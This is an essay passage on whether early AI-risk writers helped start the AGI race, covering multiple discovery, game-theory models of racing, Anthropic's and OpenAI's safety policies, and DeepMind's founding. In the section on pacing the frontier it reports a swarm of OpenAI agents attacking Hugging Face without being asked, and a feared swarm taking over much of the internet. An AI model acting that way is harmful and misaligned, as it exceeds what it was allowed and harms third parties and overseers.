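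In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the theory to AI. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, and they think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the modern way to make aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design.

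These cases are good evidence that the world would have had aluminium without Hall, but weaker evidence about when. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, explained why in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one apple on a tree that holds a thousand. If they choose at random, the number of apples that exactly *k* people reach for is about 1,000 × *e*⁻¹ / *k*!, so two people will choose the same apple about 184 times, three people 61 times and four people 15 times. These figures are close to those of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected 264 multiple discoveries, including 179 doubles, 51 triples and 17 quadruples. But nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples. The historical rate of duplication therefore fits a world in which people miss more than a third of the discoveries that are ripe at any given time. Somebody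 may make those discoveries later, possibly much later.

People nearly missed out on penicillin, for example. Katja Grace points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, so lack of demand didn't cause the delay.

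Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. But OpenAI is one of the companies whose influence is in dispute. The fact that it moved quickly once it could doesn't show that somebody else would have moved as quickly in its place.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton writes that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The industrial history accounts for the knowledge and the tools, but critics accuse the early writers of supplying the attention to AGI. Anyone who uses Merton's theory to clear those writers has to show that the attention would have come from elsewhere.

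The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot show that the race would have happened anyway, because the last two were closer to reactions to the first than to separate discoveries of the same idea. In the best cases of simultaneous invention, the inventors had never heard of each other. Altman, however, proposed OpenAI as a rival to Google, which by then owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

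The theory also predicts little about who the inventors will be or what they will want. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had jet engines running by April 1937, and their countries were at war two years later. If someone other than Hassabis or Altman had led the effort to build AGI, the machines might have been similar, but the leaders might have published more or less of their work, started more or less careful companies, or never described their project as a contest for the future of humanity.

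### Technologies that people have held back

Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, disputes the idea that a technology must arrive once it is possible and profitable. She lists technologies that she thinks are valuable but that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about half a million people a year. Biologists agreed to pause early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then adopted rules that prohibited some of them. The list also includes nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. Perhaps her best example is genetically modifying people, which might make a country more competitive. Yet hardly any country pursues it, and no treaty was needed to prevent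 it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Barnett and colleagues answer several of these. Giving up nuclear power is easy because coal and gas do nearly the same job. They think nuclear weapons are the fairer comparison, since nothing else does what they do, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. Human cloning is a harder case for them, and they reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad anyway. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the attempt collapsed within five years.

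The distinction between quick and slow advantages is a good one, but it applies less well to the period in dispute. A country that gave up advanced AI in 2026 would have reason to fear falling behind, but in 2010 AGI offered nobody a quick advantage. It was expensive, most experts thought it foolish, and no product was in sight. Investors could easily have ignored it for another decade, so the pressure that makes the race so hard to stop now cannot also explain why it started.

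Barnett and colleagues also concede more than their title suggests. They accept that people can delay a technology even if they cannot prevent it, and they write that the real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it. They end the essay by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". If a company can hasten automation, companies affect when it arrives.

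The technologies on Grace's list met resistance from regulators, ethics boards or a disgusted public. In 2012 almost nobody apart from the early writers and their readers had any such objection to AI, and without their warning there would have been even less reason for restraint. Her examples therefore do little to show that AI would have stalled if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written nothing. They are much more relevant to a scenario in which the same people gave the same warning but different advice, such as asking governments and scientists not to build AGI at all.

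In Grace's experience, the people around her hardly considered slowing AI down. She parodies their reasoning: AI might kill everyone, so we should design a godlike AI of perfect goodness; fifteen years later that has turned out to be hard, but trying to stop the dangerous kind would mean coordinating lots of people, and we aren't delusional. She complains of a double standard, because the community met enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but treated political difficulties as a reason not to start. She admits that she saw only one corner of the community, and she is only tentatively in favour of slowing AI down. Still, the reply that the race was inevitable is much less convincing from people who never tried an alternative.

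### Whether expecting a race helps to cause one

Grace also asks whether the incentives to race are as strong as people assume, and she uses a small game to find out. Two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit, and a player who has more weapons than the other takes ten units from them. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does, which is how people usually picture an arms race. AI may be different because the winner may be the AI itself, as she writes in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). So she supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose ten units and nobody wins anything. The average results, with Alice's first in each pair, are:

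| | Bob builds | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| Alice refrains | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If Bob is going to build, Alice loses less by building too, but otherwise she should refrain.

More generally, if the chance of ruin is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is better than refraining only when *p* is below 45%. Against a player who builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and refraining is worth −10, so building is better whenever *p* is below 90%. Both players therefore build if *p* is below 45%, and neither builds if it is above 90%. In between, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up. Human extinction would certainly be more than ten times as bad as paying for a research programme, which would make refraining attractive at much lower levels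 of danger.

In that middle range, the charge that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling has a precise meaning. Two developers who both think AGI is quite dangerous might leave it alone until one becomes convinced that the other will build it anyway. Ngo's phrase about jumping down the slippery slope describes the same mistake. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the founders of Mechanize, Luke Drago rejects their determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the founders treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent, when people might get better at it.

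The best answer is that the players disagree about the danger. Suppose Bob thinks the chance of ruin is 5%. He will build whether or not Alice does, and Alice, who still thinks it is 50%, will then lose less by building too. One well-funded, unworried rival is enough to start a race, and AI has always had plenty of unworried people. Yudkowsky made much the same point in a 2022 post that Grace quotes, writing that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

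That was reasonable to believe in 2022. It is less convincing about 2010 or 2015, because an unworried rival only puts pressure on others if it is also trying to build AGI. Facebook and Baidu were then mostly trying to recognise photographs and speech. The rival that worried OpenAI's founders was Google, and Google's openly declared AGI project was DeepMind, where Legg was already worried about the danger. So many of the people racing each other at the start had heard the warning. If they had all held back, an unworried company would probably have taken up the goal eventually, but it would first have had to think of the goal itself.

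Grace thinks even a short delay would have been worthwhile. A year gives researchers more time to work on safety, governments a chance to change their minds, and the public a chance to notice what is happening. People who expect the same disaster a year later tend to see the year as worthless. She considers this a bad mental habit, in which people imagine that any force is unlimited and that a temporary delay doesn't count.

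She also denies that someone who is sure the race will happen must therefore join it. In another of her models, Alice and Bob divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and Bob puts everything into capabilities. Alice has an even chance of being first if she does the same, and no chance if she works only on safety. Bob is slightly more likely than Alice to misuse a victory, and he gets half the benefit of her safety work. An AI that nobody has aligned brings a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance of a permanently mediocre future. In the model, Alice does best by working only on safety and letting Bob win, though most people would say she should race. This is because it is better for Bob to win with half of her precautions than for her to win with none.

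## The reply that it was better to have careful people at the front

In 2021 the founders of Anthropic faced a choice much like Alice's in Grace's model, and they decided to compete. Their defenders can concede that the danger-and-remedy argument moved people and that some of those people built AI companies. But the defenders think this made the world safer, because otherwise people who worried less would have led the field.

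Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes with some scorn. If powerful AI "is coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-minded developers among those building the most capable models than leave that work to others. This argument depends on two assumptions, that powerful AI is inevitable and that the company's own developers will be careful. It would work just as well if the remedy claim were false and superintelligence protected nobody from other dangers.

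### Anthropic's case for building the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes this argument at length. It says a major reason the company exists is that safety research has to use frontier models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against a written list of principles. Researchers also need to check whether methods that work on smaller models still work on larger ones. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

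The company admits that this creates a "difficult trade-off". Building such models may hasten the arrival of dangerous ones, but safety researchers who stay far behind the frontier will be slower to learn what they need to know. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was to hold some things back. It generally did not publish research meant to increase capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it only once the best public models had nearly caught up. It also promised to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards.

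Anthropic's task depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, Anthropic's work matters less and mostly brings the benefits sooner. If it is hard but possible, Anthropic hopes to find methods that everyone can use. If it is practically impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and the company's job is to prove this and raise the alarm. Anthropic adds that it should act as though it may be in this last situation until it has enough evidence otherwise. That is a demanding rule for a company that trains frontier models, which could easily mistake a lack of visible trouble for evidence of safety. *Core views* warns that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist.

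In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, Andy Matuschak finds it unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. He writes that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, so a claim that they will resist needs a long defence. He also asks why other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the second question more fully three years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly makes others want to match it. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Customers and journalists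 sometimes have a similar effect. He claims that Anthropic's existence can lower the total risk from AI.

Amodei denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Yudkowsky's theory in 2008 depended on one group getting there first, whereas Amodei's assumes several developers and tries to improve all of them. But he concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says in a footnote that it works to some extent from behind, so setting an example is a weaker reason to be at the very front. The need to experiment on the strongest models is a better reason, although a company could do many of those experiments without selling the models.

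### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy had tried a cheaper version of the strategy in 2017, when it funded OpenAI, which was already at the front, in return for a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would take the seat and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and said the case for the grant depended on it.

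Open Philanthropy reasoned that very few organisations were trying to build AI that could transform the world, were advancing the field, and employed leading researchers. It could confidently name only OpenAI and DeepMind. It thought that working closely with one of them would make safety research more respectable and improve career prospects for people who wanted to do it. It also thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risks. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant to MIRI that year of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what the foundation gave OpenAI.

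The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for spreading AI widely, but it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements" and thought OpenAI's leaders shared its values. It disclosed that it had unusually close ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers there, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave the foundation good information about OpenAI, but some of its advisers also had a stake in what it concluded.

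Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the company must be getting something else, most obviously endorsement as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. The foundation said it was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's funding it was providing, but Ngo's figures suggest that this share was much larger than it appeared.

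It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. In the discussion under *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter writes that Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is difficult to establish what any board member changed. The same commenter thinks it is a mistake to say the grant helped create OpenAI, which is fair, since the company was more than a year old when it received the grant.

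The foundation had set a better test in advance, which was whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. There is little public evidence that it did. Four years after the grant, the Amodeis and several colleagues had left to found a competitor, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. The foundation had picked these leaders as the careful people to support, but two of its closest contacts inside the company came to think they could do better elsewhere.

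### What the rivals copied

Safety policies are the best evidence that rivals follow a careful company. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models and included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In all three, the company lists dangerous capabilities to test for and what it will do if a model has them.

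Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish policies of this kind, which gave those that had not yet done so a reason unrelated to recruiting. But Anthropic had shown that a company could publish such a policy and still attract customers, which must have made it easier for governments to ask for that promise.

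More companies also now publish reports on their models' dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal things that are embarrassing for the companies and alarming for everyone else. This supports the claim that developers at the frontier can inform governments and the public. But Mowshowitz doubts that the reports would restrain a company that wanted to cheat. He thinks xAI, Meta or Anthropic could meet a legal requirement without much difficulty while ignoring its purpose.

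### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is defensible on Anthropic's own terms, because a pause may simply give the lead to a less careful company just behind. But a close race is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners, and the old pledge was valuable mainly because it applied then. Under the new rule, the behaviour of Anthropic's rivals helps to decide how careful Anthropic is, whereas the Race to the Top was supposed to make rivals more careful by Anthropic's example.

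The company had already moved away from its early restraint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The post says Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that the company described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. *Core views* is more ambiguous, since it says the company must not fall far behind and doesn't promise to stay second. Still, it describes holding Claude back as a deliberate choice, and someone who joined or invested in 2022 could reasonably have expected that restraint to continue.

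Neither change shows that Anthropic's leaders were insincere. But Matuschak had predicted this kind of pressure, and the company's main protection against it was a promise the company itself could rewrite.

### The call for a slower pace

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could soon make progress too fast for anyone to control. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet.

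Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, a Bulgarian report on the essay, Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish their main findings without the company editing them.

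OpenAI's response is the clearest case of a rival matching Anthropic. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But OpenAI had its own reasons, since its agents had carried out the attack. Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The idea also did not come only from Amodei. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter asking for the ability to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

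Other support was vaguer. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes falls well short of endorsing the plan. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis was supportive, that President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that the accord relies on self-regulation and that Trump called it "morally binding".

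In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until they had better ways to monitor their models. He wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). OpenAI published its own internal scores, even though this would help competitors see how far it had got. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no reports of other developers agreeing, and Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

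The measure would be hard to apply across companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 120 units. A model that divides the passage into 100 pieces scores 1.2 per piece, and one that divides it into 150 scores 0.8. A common limit on the raw score would therefore stop Anthropic sooner for no good reason. Companies could correct for this, but each would have a commercial interest in which correction they chose.

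Anthropic then took several steps on its own. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. These steps were a sacrifice because it had just gone public and investors were watching its growth.

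Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next one. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. He said the company might lengthen the wait, but for now it is less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommended. Mowshowitz adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has let its evaluators see everything an employee can, because both have trade secrets to protect.

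Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. This is consistent with *Core views*, and he may be right about research. But a delay in 2023 could have had other benefits, such as giving governments time to write laws before several companies were spending enormous sums to keep up with one another. He thinks slowing down is more useful now, but it is also harder.

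Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out or why he would then act on it. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every country. If Amodei would oppose even that, the danger from rivals cannot be his only reason to continue.

### Who would have led instead

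Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on what the field would have been like without it. Suppose that other developers would have run a risk *c* of catastrophe, and that Anthropic would run a risk *k* if it led. Its chance of leading is *q*. Its example lowers its rivals' risk by *t*, but its presence makes everyone hurry, which adds *h* to the risk whoever leads. Joining the race then reduces the total risk if

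*q*(*c* − *k*) + (1 − *q*)*t* > *h*.

With invented numbers and an even chance of leading, the most extra risk from haste that Anthropic could cause without making matters worse is:

| Risk without Anthropic | Risk if Anthropic leads | Improvement in rivals | Most haste can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | none | 15 points |
| 40% | 30% | none | 5 points |
| 40% | 30% | 5 points | 7.5 points |
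| 40% | 40% | 5 points | 2.5 points |

The first row applies if the people who would otherwise have led the field dismissed the danger altogether. That could plausibly have happened without the three companies, since LeCun at Facebook and Ng at Google and later Baidu thought such fears misplaced. But laboratories like theirs were not yet trying to build AGI, so the comparison also has to allow for the years before they started.

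It poorly describes the choice in 2021, when the developers ahead of Anthropic were OpenAI and DeepMind, whose leaders had also called AGI a threat to humanity. The second and third rows are closer to that situation, and they justify much less haste. Anthropic's defenders could cite the attack on Hugging Face as proof that OpenAI was much less careful. Amodei does not go that far, since he writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The last row is closer to Mowshowitz's view. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so its influence on others can justify only a little acceleration.

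The alternative leader might also be an authoritarian state. Amodei insists that such states must not build powerful AI first, and many people who would trust Google as much as Anthropic would agree with him. This is a reason to want some company in a democracy to lead, but it does not by itself require an additional company. It also permits a slower pace if the lead is comfortable. Romero thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead, and Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes.

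Ngo objects that the race became so hard to avoid partly because of Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, which helped create the competition that Amodei now gives as a reason for leading it. Anthropic's own history supports Ngo on the facts. *Core views* says that in 2019 several of its future founders showed that AI improves predictably as models get larger and train on more data. The same team then led the work on GPT-3, which the document calls arguably the first modern large language model. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had already reported a similar pattern in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), so someone else might well have built such a model eventually, but Amodei's team was first.

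Founding Anthropic could still have been right. By 2021 GPT-3 existed, and Amodei could not undo it by staying out. But his time at OpenAI was itself an attempt to have careful people at the front, with Open Philanthropy's support, and any judgement of the strategy should include its results. OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic began as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each time, people who thought the leading laboratory was not careful enough added a competitor. Even Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has come to doubt the strategy. This reasoning can be repeated indefinitely, because somebody can always believe that they would be more careful than whoever is ahead.

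## What moved the founders of DeepMind

When DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, nobody was running a well-funded laboratory that aimed at AGI, so they could not argue, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic later did, that somebody safer should compete with whoever was ahead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could still have influenced them, either by persuading them to build AGI or by leading them to people who would pay for it. The evidence for the second is much stronger.

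### Shane Legg's hopes and fears

Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was working on AGI well before he became known for warning about it. Around 2000 he worked in New York with Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind was trying to build a thinking machine. He later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as the title for a book. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed his expectations around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He reasoned that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially, so programs that could use them to learn would become more and more valuable. This argument for expecting AGI did not depend on whether it would be dangerous.

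Legg's doctorate was also supervised by people who wanted to build such machines. *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a notice of his thesis defence from the Swiss university USI, lists Marcus Hutter as his adviser and Jürgen Schmidhuber as co-adviser. The thesis is mostly about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, but at the end Legg writes that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. The Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize that year.

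By then Legg had been in contact with Yudkowsky's circle for years through the SL4 mailing list, and in 2009 he gave his own version of their warning. On Halloween he spoke to about 50 people at a British transhumanist group's meeting at Birkbeck College in London. The programme included the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea (*Machine super intelligence 31st October*, 2009). Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, describes the last of Legg's 43 slides. It assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would be extremely powerful, and researchers would know how to build strong neural networks and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, but nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI. Some groups would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers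 about a thousand times faster than their own machines, and a superintelligence might then suddenly appear.

Wood considered two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which looked very hard because they worked independently in many countries. The other was to hope that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. Within about a year, Legg had instead co-founded a company that worked on brain-like AGI. Its first famous program combined neural networks with learning from reward, two of the ingredients on his slide.

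The LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a blog post from that year in which Legg explained his reasoning. He understood the Singularity Institute to believe that AGI was so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct design could make it safe. He thought that relying on a single, heavily constrained project meant "almost certain failure". He proposed a parent organisation that would fund several promising AGI teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

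Legg agreed with the institute that AGI was dangerous and that somebody would probably build it soon, but he rejected its plan. He thought researchers could do most of the safety work after they knew what kind of machine they had, which left much less time to discover that a design could not be made safe. Yudkowsky had warned against accumulating methods that work without understanding why, and Legg's plan allowed researchers to do that until quite late.

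Shane Legg, one of the people critics now accuse of starting the AI race, was still worried about AI a year after founding DeepMind. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, which NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* later drew on, he was asked how likely human extinction was within a year of roughly human-level AI. He answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought too few people knew about the danger, but he also feared that if mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

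### Demis Hassabis's older ambition

Hassabis describes his own motives quite differently. He was a chess prodigy who designed video games as a teenager, ran a games studio, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. In June 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that AI had been his main goal for more than 30 years, according to a transcript that McDowell (2026) introduces. The idea came, he said, from science fiction, Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and biographies of scientists such as Alan Turing. He wanted to understand the nature of time and reality, decided that one lifetime was too short for all the big questions, and set out to build a tool that would help scientists answer them. If DeepMind had failed, he said, he would have found a way to keep doing this "in academia or wherever".

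People often make their past look more orderly than it was, and a famous founder has reason to. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), places his decision to build AGI near the end of his doctorate, which he finished in 2009. That is much closer to when he met Legg. Still, he had already spent years trying to write programs that behaved intelligently, and he chose neuroscience because he hoped the brain would suggest better ones. He does not seem to have needed Bostrom or Yudkowsky for the idea.

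DeepMind's original business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This is close to the remedy claim, which Hassabis still makes. He said at Stanford that he would be much more worried about climate, energy and disease if he did not think something like AI was on the way. But Hassabis mainly wanted superintelligence to make discoveries, while Bostrom wanted it to protect people from other inventions. Hassabis's plan therefore gives even someone who has never thought about existential risk a reason to build AGI.

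The warning mattered more in bringing Hassabis and Legg together. In Mallaby's account, the two bonded over Legg's warning at a lecture in 2009, and TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) says they met at a lecture on AI safety. That lecture could well have been the Halloween talk, but Wood's report does not mention Hassabis. They would probably have met anyway, since both were researchers at University College London's Gatsby unit, which studies the mathematics of the brain. But most scientists in 2009 thought AGI was a foolish subject, and anyone who feared it evidently believed that people could build it. Hassabis may have seen Legg's fear as a sign that he had found a colleague who took the project seriously, even if it did not change his own plans.

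Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, fits the charge least well. According to *Book Review*, he never believed in superintelligence the way the others did. He was more interested in practical improvements, such as better pagers for nurses.

### Thiel's money

The founders first tried British investors, who found the plan confusing. Legg knew people in the United States who would understand it. In August 2010 he and Hassabis went to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit, a conference series that Thiel had helped Yudkowsky start. According to *Book Review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Metz's *Genius Makers* adds that Hassabis won a proper meeting by talking to Thiel, a keen player, about chess. The introduction therefore gave them access to Thiel, but Hassabis still had to persuade him to invest.

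Metz writes that Thiel supplied £1.4 million of an initial £2 million. Torres gives $1.85 million, which looks like the same sum converted at a much later exchange rate, because £1.4 million was worth about $2.2 million at the end of 2010. On either figure, Thiel provided most of the money. Speaking at Stanford, Hassabis recalled the company's entire early funding as "the couple of million dollars" and said the founders took no salary.

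The company could easily have failed at this stage. Its researchers wanted a program to learn the video game Pong using only the picture on the screen. Hassabis says the program did not win a single point for several months. The money was running out, and he wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. If the company had started with half the money, it might have closed before then.

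Tallinn invested in 2011, apparently because he was worried about AI. That August he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and that he feared it would wipe them out, according to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the blog Backreaction. Thiel's reasons were more mixed. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, says that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would. He had doubts about its location and compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to *Book Review*, on the site AI Book Review. By late 2012 he declined to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and AI too mainstream.

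Goertzel, Legg's former employer, shows how hard it was to raise money for AGI without such help. He published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in October 2010, so he was plainly willing to build AGI without accepting the warning. The same month, in *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he wrote that his company could pay for only a small amount of work on his AGI project, and only by attaching it to work for customers. He had been asking for roughly the same small team for about five years. Investors may have thought that Hassabis and Legg had better ideas. Goertzel was also an adviser to the Singularity Institute, so knowing the right people did not guarantee funding.

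### One laboratory, under outside oversight

Hassabis originally hoped that a single laboratory would build AGI for all of humanity, with the best scientists working as one team. Mallaby described this hope to the writer James Pethokoukis in *FP! Week In Review #41*, a July 2026 issue of Pethokoukis's newsletter. With no rivals, the laboratory could test each system 25 times before releasing it. Mallaby calls the idea crazy in retrospect but thinks it was natural in 2010, when AI could not recognise a photograph of a cat. Nearly everyone in the world who strongly believed in AGI could then fit into one conference in San Francisco, and they seemed like a single community.

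This hope depended on AI not working, because as soon as DeepMind got impressive results, other people would want to build AGI too and would have no reason to join Hassabis. The LessWrong discussion *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* imagined $450 million going to AGI projects over ten years, with about a third of it paying for 1,500 person-years of basic research, and predicted that anything resembling progress would easily attract more money. Google later paid more than $450 million for DeepMind alone.

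Hassabis agreed to sell DeepMind because he hated raising money and could not raise enough. He tried to keep control of the technology through the terms of the sale. Facebook was also interested, but he and his colleagues preferred Google partly because it seemed to care more about safety. TBPN Digest lists two conditions of the 2014 deal: Google would not use DeepMind's work for weapons, and an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI.

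Neither condition lasted. The oversight committee held a tense meeting in 2015 at SpaceX, one of Musk's companies, and Musk, a committee member, helped found OpenAI that same year. Mallaby told Pethokoukis that Hassabis then spent three years in a secret legal fight with Alphabet, Google's parent company, about the oversight it had promised. Hassabis lost, and no such committee exists today. Google has completely absorbed DeepMind and sells technology to the military. In February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-signed, Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

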